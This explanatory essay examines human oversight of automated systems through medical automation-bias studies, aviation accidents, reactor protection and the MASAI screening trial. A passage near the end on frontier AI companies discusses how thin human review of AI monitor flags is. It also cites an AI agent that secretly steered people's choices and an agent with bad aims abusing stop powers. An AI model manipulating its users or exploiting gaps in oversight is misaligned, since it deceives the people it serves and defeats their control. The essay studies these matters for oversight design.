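A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked at brain scans from 20 cases with and without a system that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When the system raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without it. Their experience seems to have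 protected them completely, although each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

A machine can also mislead people when it fails to raise an alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment with ten British breast-screening readers. On cases where the AI had missed the cancer, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so these figures don't estimate detection rates in ordinary screening. But they suggest that the absence of an alarm can reassure people as an explicit all-clear does.

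These problems also arise with human advice. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

People also reject good advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have scored much higher if they had deferred to it. The underlying problem is that people struggle to tell good advice from bad, which the Nigerian health workers could hardly do.

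### A machine that got steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a machine is failing. In the study, 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system for each. They had read that the system was 96% accurate in earlier tests, but it was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong.

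Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the machine was always wrong, so participants were right only when they rejected its recommendation. This means they rejected 58% of its recommendations in the last block, yet most never reported that it was failing. They seem to have treated each disagreement as a separate event, and their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the machine.

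Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. This didn't help, although many people recommend it as a precaution because it makes the doctor think about the case before the machine influences her. In the last block, this group scored 52%, while those who saw the recommendation first scored 65%. The lower-scoring group's initial answers remained about as accurate as before, so its final scores fell because participants changed correct answers to wrong ones.

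The experiment was small and artificial. Real systems rarely go from excellent to useless within 40 cases, and a real malfunction might be harder to notice. A doctor who sees the patient in person has more information than a recording provides, but a busy doctor has less time to think.

Asking for a judgement first has another possible use, though. If a doctor is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, they disagree on a two-way choice with probability

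h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m.

By this calculation, a doctor who is right 80% of the time will disagree with the machine in 26% of cases when the machine is right 90% of the time, 50% when it is right half the time, and 80% when it is always wrong. A hospital that recorded both answers would therefore see disagreements about triple if a machine that had been 90% right became always wrong, even if no individual doctor noticed. Sánchez proposes that hospitals evaluate disagreement rates as a warning sign, but nobody seems to have shown that this works in practice. Tracking disagreements would also miss a fault that misled the doctors and the machine in the same way.

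### Do people and machines do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person saw the machine's output and then made the final decision. The paper measures differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. *AutoAnalysis*, a 2026 update on generative AI by the same researchers, draws on almost entirely different experiments.

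| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Person with machine, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with machine, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Machines usually helped people, but on average the better of the two would have done better alone than they did together. The second comparison in the update uses only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. For the update, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a small sample by hand. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall loss when it counted only experiments from 2022–23, but the update gives little reason to think the loss has since gone away.

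The average in the 2024 review combines two opposite results. When people were better than the machine, the two together did better than either alone (+0.46), but when the machine was better, the two together did worse than the machine alone (−0.54). One set of experiments showed both patterns using the same arrangement for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine.

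This is a problem for the human check, which people most want to rely on when a machine takes over work it does better than they do. But the losses are not inevitable. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), radiologists classified deposits in neck arteries from written scan reports. Two senior radiologists matched the experts' classification 77% of the time unaided and 92% with a language model, which alone matched it 87% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the radiologists read only some of the reports used to test the model and always did the unaided round first.

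The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. A typical experiment had one session of 30 cases, and only 10 papers included a condition in which people were told whether their answers were right. Results tended to be better with such feedback (+0.12, against −0.17 without it), although neither figure differs clearly from zero. AI explanations were associated with a clear loss when people had no feedback (−0.31) and a possible gain when they had it (+0.30). No experiment deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

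### Losing the skill to check

Doctors who rely on a machine for months may become worse at doing the task without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

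As Sánchez notes, nobody assigned patients to these groups at random, so the results may reflect differences in the later patients, the season or some other trend. Adjusting for several such factors didn't remove the association. Still, three months of data from one country can't show that the loss lasts or that doctors in other specialties would suffer it. The study also doesn't show why detection fell. The doctors may have lost some skill, or they may have looked less carefully once they were used to having help.

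In one randomised trial, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a hospital gains 14 percentage points whenever the software is on and loses 6 whenever it is off, it will find adenomas in more patients than it would have without the software, as long as the software is on for more than about 30% of examinations. These numbers come from different hospitals, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that some loss of skill can be acceptable. The loss matters much more if the machine tends to fail when people need it most, as in a power cut, or if the same doctors are supposed to catch its errors.

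### Too much to check

Even an alert and skilled person needs time to check a machine's verdict. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes military systems that leave the final decision to people but greatly increase the number of potential targets and cut the time for each from hours to minutes or seconds. It also mentions reports that Amazon requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

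If a machine produces 300 verdicts a day and a doctor has an hour to review them, she has 12 seconds for each. She could instead examine 20 of them for three minutes each. If 5% of the machine's verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one error, and over five days that chance rises to more than 99%. The hospital can use these samples to judge whether the machine is working properly, but they don't help most of the patients whose verdicts were wrong. Checking every verdict is meant to protect each patient, but 12 seconds may be too short to catch the errors.

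Machines can also reduce the volume of work. A Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76 with the usual reading). This is much stronger evidence than any of the small experiments on automation bias, and it shows that people and machines can work well together on a serious task. It doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, because the trial compared only the overall results of the two arrangements.

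### Must a tool be better than people?

The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues argue from research on automation that, apart from some special cases, nobody should use a decision tool in high-stakes work unless it is significantly better than people at the particular task. People stay alert when a tool is obviously poor, and when a tool is nearly perfect, it hardly matters if they stop checking. Tools between these extremes are dangerous because they work well enough that people trust them but still make harmful mistakes.

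The share of cases in which an error gets through is

e × (1 − c),

where e is the machine's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the person catches. Here is an imaginary example, in which a doctor without any tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases:

| Tool | Machine's errors per 1,000 | Share the doctor catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously poor | 100 | 90% | 10 |
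| Good | 40 | 20% | 32 |
| Excellent | 5 | 0% | 5 |

The good tool makes fewer than half as many errors as the poor one, but three times as many of its errors reach patients, and the doctor would do better with no tool.

Whether this argument favours human judgement or full automation depends on the tool. It favours leaving the decision to the doctor with the good tool, and letting the machine apply the standard alone with the excellent one, because there the doctor's check adds nothing. The argument counts most heavily against the popular compromise, in which a fairly good machine decides and a person watches. It has no bearing on who should set the standard, since a machine's errors can't be counted without one.

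A poor tool keeps people alert only if they know it is poor, so the evidence doesn't fit the table neatly. Zerilli and colleagues think people will be suspicious of the special cases, which include plainly fallible tools that have information people lack, such as those that estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. But Dratsch's radiologists followed suggestions that were wrong 30% of the time, and most of the heart-sound participants never reported that their system had become less accurate than a coin toss.

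Zerilli and colleagues also write as if "better than human" and "nearly perfect" meant the same thing. If doctors miss 20% of cases and a machine misses 10%, the machine is better than human but not nearly perfect. Using it unchecked would halve the misses, but an effective check could reduce them further, so it would be a mistake to stop looking for one.

Third, the comparison can shift after a hospital adopts the machine. If the Polish result reflects a real loss of skill, a machine that was no better than the doctors at first could become "better than human" because the doctors got worse. A hospital should therefore record how well its staff do before adopting the machine.

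The rule proposed by Zerilli and colleagues might also forbid useful tools. It would usually keep the machine out where people are better, but Vaccaro and colleagues found the largest gains from combining people and machines in those cases. However, those gains come mostly from single sessions, and people may become complacent only after months with a reliable tool. These experiments don't show whether the bird-watchers would still reach 90% after a year.

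### What might improve the check

There is little evidence that training helps people check a machine's advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately faulty advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course helped a little or not at all. According to RSNA, the radiological society, Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions. In the 2024 review, showing the machine's confidence made no significant difference.

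Some researchers recommend planting errors to keep people alert. Bainbridge thought artificially raising a computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Zerilli and colleagues find the idea promising because people watch a less reliable machine more closely, but they accept that it needs more research. In Dratsch's experiment, frequent errors alone didn't protect people, so whoever plants an error should probably reveal it straight afterwards.

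A clinic could at least measure its own checking by planting errors. The software's real misses are too rare for this, but someone could add one invented record, wrongly flagged green, to the health worker's list each week. If she caught 35 of 50 in a year, the clinic would know that she catches about 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. However, an invented record comes with no child to examine, so this would test how well she reads notes but not how well she examines patients.

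To counter loss of skill, Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally for the same reason. This is sensible, but the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that it is enough. The doctors did an average of 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the three months after its introduction, and their detection rate still fell.

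Practice may work better when people find out what they missed, which doctors usually don't after a colonoscopy. On one morning a week, the girl's clinic could hide the flags until the health worker has recorded her decision, then show them before the family leaves. The children would still get the software's full help, and the clinic could count disagreements. Follow-up calls to the families would show the health worker which of her decisions and which of the flags had been wrong. Since she would see so few serious illnesses, she would also need practice cases with known outcomes from other clinics.

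## Dividing authority between people and machines

A clinic can divide the work between the health worker and the software by hiding the flags until she has recorded her decision. There are several other ways to divide it, which differ mostly in what happens when the two disagree or when one of them does nothing.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | In the girl's clinic | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
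| The machine advises | The software shows a flag, and the health worker decides | Her decision stands |
| A person may reject the machine's verdict | The software books an ambulance unless she cancels it within ten minutes | Her decision stands if she acts in time |
| The machine may reject a person's decision | The software won't close the visit until somebody has examined the girl again | The machine's verdict stands |
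| The machine refers some cases | The software clears the easy cases and leaves the others to her | They don't, because only one of them judges each case |
| Two evaluators judge independently | Each records a verdict before seeing the other's | A rule agreed beforehand settles it |

A clinic could truthfully claim that the health worker has the final say whether the software only advises her or books an ambulance that she can cancel. But the two arrangements differ when she is too busy to look at the screen, because the advice then has no effect while the ambulance still comes. If the software instead sent children home unless she objected, a sick child it missed would go home whenever she was too busy to check. The clinic should therefore choose the default by asking which error is worse.

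In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify arrangements by how much a person's answer can change the result. A route planner might offer a driver a single route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the journey with her step by step. Chiodo and colleagues think step-by-step planning has the most potential for safety, partly because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. It can also make a large choice manageable, since twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million routes (2²⁰), far too many to choose from in a list. Accepting or rejecting a single route is the most vulnerable to tiredness, automation bias and a lack of courage to stop the process, but the driver only has to recognise a bad route and needn't know a better one.

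Machines already overrule people's decisions in medicine. A public defibrillator won't give a shock unless it detects a heart rhythm that a shock can treat, however certain the bystander is. A veto can also work in only one direction, so that the clinic's software might be able to keep the girl for a second examination but never to send home a child whom the health worker wants to refer. As with the health worker's overrides, a veto that adds caution needs to be right far less often than one that removes it.

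When two evaluators judge the same case independently, the rule for combining their judgments sets part of the standard for a good decision, as a threshold does. Suppose the health worker and the software each miss 10% of seriously ill children and each raise a false alarm for 5% of the others, and their errors are unrelated. If either can refer a child to hospital, together they miss 1% of the seriously ill children (0.1 × 0.1) and raise false alarms for 9.75% of the others (1 − 0.95²). If both must agree to refer a child, they miss 19% and raise false alarms for 0.25%.

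### When to refer a case

A machine that refers some cases needs a rule for choosing them. Let L(machine) be the expected loss if the machine judges a particular case, L(person) the expected loss if a person does, and c the cost of the person's time. The machine should refer the case when

L(machine) > L(person) + c.

Applying this rule requires estimating how likely the person is to be wrong, as well as the machine. If each has a 50% chance of being wrong about a case, referring it to the person only wastes her time.

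Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases, 950 routine and 50 unusual. The machine is wrong in 2% of the routine cases and 40% of the unusual ones. A doctor is wrong in 5% of the routine cases and 20% of the unusual ones. In the last column of the table, an error in an unusual case counts as 19 times as bad as an error in a routine one.

| Who judges | Errors in routine cases | Errors in unusual cases | Total errors | Weighted loss |
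|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 19 | 20 | 39 | 399 |
| Doctor alone | 47.5 | 10 | 57.5 | 237.5 |
| Machine refers every unusual case | 19 | 10 | 29 | 209 |
| Machine recognises and refers half of them | 19 | 15 | 34 | 304 |

The hospital can't choose an arrangement from error rates alone, because the best choice also depends on how bad each error is. If all errors are equally bad, the machine does better than the doctor, and having it refer unusual cases to her improves results further, even if it misses some. If errors in unusual cases are much worse than other errors, the doctor does better than the machine. Perfect referral is then only slightly better than leaving every case to her, and referral that catches half the unusual cases is worse. The choice therefore depends a good deal on whether the machine can recognise unusual cases, which machines do least well when a case is only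 slightly unusual.

Referring routine cases by mistake does less harm. Each mistaken referral adds 0.03 errors on average, because the doctor is wrong in 5% of routine cases and the machine in 2%. If all errors count equally, about 167 mistaken referrals would cancel out the 5 errors that the hospital avoids by recognising half the unusual cases, though that many referrals would take up a lot of the doctor's day.

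The calculation also assumes that the doctor stays as accurate as she was. She may lose her sense of what an ordinary case looks like if she sees only unusual ones, and she may follow the machine's provisional verdict if she is shown it. If her error rate in unusual cases reached 40%, referring them to her would achieve nothing.

### When the reviewer runs out of time

Suppose an unusual case takes the doctor six minutes and she has two hours. She can review 20 of the 50 cases, which prevents 4 errors (20 × 0.2). If she hurries through all 50 and her error rate rises from 20% to 35%, she prevents only 2.5 errors (50 × 0.05), so she does better to review 20 properly.

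She should also start with the cases where a minute of review prevents the most harm, which needn't be the hardest ones. A ten-minute review that lowers the chance of an error by 20 percentage points gains 2 points a minute. A two-minute review that lowers it by 10 points gains 5 points a minute, so it should come first if the errors are equally serious. The hospital must then decide what happens to the cases nobody reaches. It can leave them waiting, let the machine's verdict stand, or give all those patients the more cautious treatment. Waymo's cars waited during the San Francisco power cut, and some blocked the road.

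A machine can save time by asking a person about part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied this with scientific papers submitted to a conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, had language models score all ten, and asked which aspects were worth a human reviewer's time. Under a simple linear model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

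(effect on the final judgement)² × (variation in people's scores that the machine's scores don't explain).

A large gap between the machine's ratings and people's isn't always a reason to ask people for their judgment. If the clinic's software always rates children's breathing one point too low, the clinic can add a point to each rating without having a health worker check. But if the software gives every child the same score for drowsiness, while health workers' scores vary widely from child to child and help predict serious illness, the clinic should ask a health worker about drowsiness.

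In the study, human scores on three well-chosen aspects predicted a paper's overall rating almost as well as human scores on all ten. But a language model extracted those scores from old reviews, and no reviewer answered questions about individual aspects. Tan and colleagues accept that this probably makes the results look too good. The best three aspects were also the same for every paper, so a fixed checklist did as well here as a rule that adapts to each case. These results don't justify assuming that three questions would be enough to assess a sick child.

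### The Überlingen collision

There isn't always time to refer a decision to a person. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, usually called TCAS, that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the crew 48 seconds before that moment and gives an instruction at 35 seconds, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of a 2002 accident. The two aircraft's systems coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The designers expected each crew to be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds. In the remaining 30 seconds, each aircraft would move about 750 feet, putting about 1,500 feet between them.

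On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a DHL cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling both while guiding a late arrival from another screen about ten feet away. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision alarm and his main telephone line. A German controller saw the danger and tried three times to call him.

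The Zurich controller noticed the danger late and ordered the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision avoidance system instructed its crew to climb, and the DHL aircraft's system instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that their instructions conflicted. The commander answered that the controller was "guiding us down", and they kept descending. The controller repeated his order and told them about traffic on their right, although the DHL aircraft was on their left. The DHL crew followed their system's instruction and descended too. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the two systems issued their instructions, and all 71 people died.

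If both crews had followed their machines, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. The controller's order might also have worked. If the DHL aircraft had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below it. The disaster happened because one crew obeyed a person and the other obeyed a machine.

Both crews were following their training. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection, and the manufacturer's guide to the system described it as a backup to air traffic control. DHL's manual clearly required pilots to follow the machine. The German BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) lists the late order and the Tupolev's descent against the machine's instruction as causes. It also lists contradictory international rules and a company that had for years let one controller work alone at night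 while the other rested.

The same conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster in Japan 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its pilots obeyed him despite their machine's instruction to climb, while the other crew followed their own machine's instruction to descend. The pilots saw each other in time, but the sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. A few weeks after the Überlingen collision, Japan's investigators sent a letter recommending that pilots always comply with the machine.

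The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now explicitly requires pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system's instruction at once, even against a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Until the system issues an instruction, the controller is in charge. Drozdowski's *ACAS Bulletin 22*, published by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes pilots who ignored the controller too early, after only a warning or a glance at the traffic display.

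Written rules don't guarantee that people will follow them. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, cites a year of European radar data in which crews followed only 38% of the machine's instructions correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. Radar tracks can't show why. Some of the crews who manoeuvred in the opposite direction may have had a good reason, but it seems unlikely that all of them did.

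A TCAS instruction therefore takes precedence over the controller's, but a pilot still has to carry it out. This authority covers one kind of decision and lasts about half a minute. People also set the standard TCAS applies, including the 35-second threshold.

### Machines that take the controls

Hard turns in fighter aircraft drain blood from the brain, and pilots sometimes black out while diving towards the ground. An unconscious pilot can't follow an instruction, so the system that the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in 2014 flies the aircraft itself. It continually compares the predicted flight path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had blacked out over Arizona, and the Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

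The system's engineers required it first to do no harm, then to avoid getting in the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. They put staying out of the way ahead of preventing collisions because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a machine that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, and a conscious pilot can cancel the manoeuvre.

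Nuclear reactors shut themselves down in much the same spirit. In a common design, four separate channels measure a quantity such as pressure, and the reactor shuts down if any two of them pass the limit. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of a false reading that would trigger a shutdown, and the channels fail independently. The chance that at least two do so together is

6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.06%.

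Suppose instead that there is a real emergency and each channel has a 1% chance of missing it. The system fails only if at least three channels miss it, and the probability of that is about 4 in a million. A single sensor would fail 1% of the time in both situations. The calculation underestimates the risk if one cause can affect several channels, for example if a technician makes the same mistake on all four.

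In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power failure makes the rods drop and stops the chain reaction. Operators can also start a shutdown, so either the machine or a person can stop the reactor, and people decide when to restart it. A shutdown doesn't end every danger, because the fuel still needs cooling afterwards, as Three Mile Island showed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

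The 737 MAX also had an automatic system that could act against its pilots. Boeing added the system because new engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, the system moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the system used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The system kept pushing the nose down, and the captain raised it again more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off the same system on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

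The pilots could turn the system off with a pair of switches. But Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual, and assumed that a crew would quickly recognise the problem as a familiar fault in the tail controls. The false reading set off other warnings, which made the problem harder to recognise. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but then couldn't move the tail by hand at high speed. When they restored the power, the system pushed the nose down again. The right to override the system didn't help crews who had so little time and information.

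Boeing originally designed the system for a rare high-speed manoeuvre and required a signal from a second kind of sensor before it could act. It later extended the system to lower speeds, dropped the second signal and let the system move the tail about four times as far. The revised version compares both angle sensors and stays off if they disagree. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling back. With two sensors, the computer can tell that one is wrong but not which one. Switching off is sensible here because the aircraft can fly without the system, whereas a reactor's protection system can't simply switch off when its sensors disagree.

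### Why some of these machines deserve their authority

All of these systems had a narrow standard that was easy to state, whether it was "don't hit the ground" or, on the 737 MAX, "don't let the nose get too high". A narrow standard is valuable because engineers can check whether the machine met it, but it doesn't protect against a false sensor reading.

Independent sources of information seem to have mattered more. The reactor has four channels, and TCAS worked at Überlingen because it didn't depend on the controller's alarm or telephone. The F-16 system is a partial exception, since it relies on a stored map, which would not show a mast built after the map was made.

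Testing helps only if it covers how the machine will be used. A developer who gives a machine more power, or moves it to new conditions, needs to repeat the tests with broken sensors and with people who don't know what is about to happen. Such a test could have checked Boeing's assumption about how quickly crews would react.

The cases also differ in how much harm a mistaken intervention does. A false instruction from TCAS usually moves an aircraft a few hundred feet, and a false reactor shutdown means some lost electricity, but the system on the 737 MAX could repeat its mistake until the aircraft crashed. These few well-known cases don't prove a general rule, but they suggest questions to ask before letting a machine override a person.

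The girl's clinic wouldn't meet these conditions. Its standard is partly vague, the software and the health worker rely on much the same notes, and the clinic nearly always has the few minutes a second examination takes.

### Replacing one of two readers

Hospitals can sometimes replace part of a human check without leaving the final decision to a machine. The Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier, MASAI, compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a system in which AI scored each woman's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. If the ten scores were equally common, this would cut readings by 45%, close to the 44% the trial measured.

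Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The results cover interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. These include cancers that the readers missed and some fast-growing ones that were not yet there at screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without.

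The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support (a ratio of 0.88), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from about a third fewer cancers to nearly a fifth more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse, with "much worse" defined as an increase of over 20%. The result narrowly met that test, since the interval ends at an 18% increase. When the researchers chose the 20% limit, they set the standard for how large a possible increase is acceptable in return for so much less work.

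Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity comes mostly from extra cancers found at screening, about 1.4 per 1,000 women. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might have appeared after the two years of follow-up, and finding those early could save lives, but others might never have caused harm. The trial can't yet separate the two, and specificity doesn't measure the harm of treating a harmless cancer.

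Gommers, quoted by AJMC, a managed care journal, thinks the results may justify using AI to reduce radiologists' workload so they can spend time on other patients. That seems right, and the trial supports removing the second reader for most women. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial offers no direct evidence about letting a machine clear women by itself. A hospital that wanted to do that would need another trial.

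### Which decisions to reserve for people

Some recent proposals would build human authority into the machines themselves. Liu (2026), in *LERA*, argues that most automated systems act unless somebody stops them, and proposes instead that an action stay blocked until a person releases it. The proposal, from an independent researcher, includes no test of how well this works. Blocking an action is safe only when doing nothing is safe, so the rule suits actions that can wait, such as firing a missile at a distant target or restarting a reactor. It would be dangerous in the F-16 system, because an unconscious pilot can't release anything.

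AI companies now face this question in their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that AI agents at these companies write most of the code and that other AI systems do most of the checking. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. At that rate, people would need almost two years to review an incident that produced 5,000 flags, although a company would presumably review them faster in an emergency. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

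Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, want companies to disclose which decisions they will never delegate to AI. Their examples include starting large training runs, deploying a model inside the company, and shutting down agents or training runs. They would reserve decisions for people when a mistake would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects. Anthropic has said it may require human approval for certain decisions but hasn't yet said which.

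Shutdowns don't seem to belong on this list. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The reactor example suggests a better division, where a machine or a person can stop the work but only people can restart it or weaken the monitoring. But a false alarm can waste an expensive training run, and an agent with bad aims might abuse this power to stop safety research. A company could limit the damage by saving its work often and having people review every automatic stop.

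Reserving a decision for people achieves little if they approve whatever the machine recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite an experiment in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. They propose measuring this deference by planting flawed recommendations, much as the clinic could do with invented records. Apollo has tested companies' automated monitors in a similar way, so it has some interest in such tests becoming standard, but the idea is sound. Airport security already tests screeners this way by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays.

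The test will be harder to use for major decisions because they are rare. If a company plants five flawed proposals in a year, a committee that catches only 55% of flawed proposals would still have a 5% chance of rejecting all five (0.55⁵), so a perfect record would not rule out a weak committee. People who suspect a test may also look more carefully than usual.

The company must also ensure that nobody can bypass the people who are supposed to decide. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) propose listing every group of people and systems that could cause an action, but only if all its members took part. The list would include routes such as software updates, password recovery and emergency overrides. In an unreviewed analysis of their own company's design, the normal route required five separately controlled parts of the system to act together, but replacing a security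 certificate reduced this to three. A hospital could make the same kind of list for the girl's discharge. If its rules require a doctor's approval but the supplier can remove that step in an overnight update, the supplier can also decide whether a doctor sees her.

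## Responsibility, reasons and the right to a human decision

Even if machines one day judged hospital discharges more accurately than any doctor, some arguments for human judgement would still apply, because they don't depend on accuracy. They concern who answers for a decision and what people owe to somebody whose life depends on it.

### Nobody to blame

Suppose the software gives the feverish girl a green flag and she dies of pneumonia at home. The health worker followed a tool her employer had told her to use. The developers didn't write the rule behind the flag, which the model derived from old records, and couldn't have predicted this verdict. The hospital board bought a product with good test results. Nobody can sensibly punish the software. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the *responsibility gap* in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous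 weapons in 2007.

These excuses are weaker than they look. The developers couldn't predict this particular miss, but if tests showed that the software catches 90% of seriously ill children, they could predict that it would miss about one in ten. Somebody decided this was good enough and can answer for that decision. Somebody can also answer for any failure to test the software on children from distant villages.

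Sometimes there may be nobody to blame. If the software misses half as many sick children as doctors do, and everyone tested and used it carefully, the girl's death may be the unlucky result of good decisions. Careful doctors also lose patients without deserving blame. The responsibility gap is a serious objection when people escape blame they deserve, or when somebody is blamed who doesn't deserve it.

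### The nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that last position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with little control over what happened absorbs the blame for a system's failure, which protects the company and its technology. One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where the operators took much of the blame for misreading the plant because of misleading information from its control panel.

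A crash in Arizona in March 2018 partly fits the description. An Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Its software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly to blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had given her the dull job of watching a car that rarely needed intervention, which people do badly, and she was the only person the courts punished.

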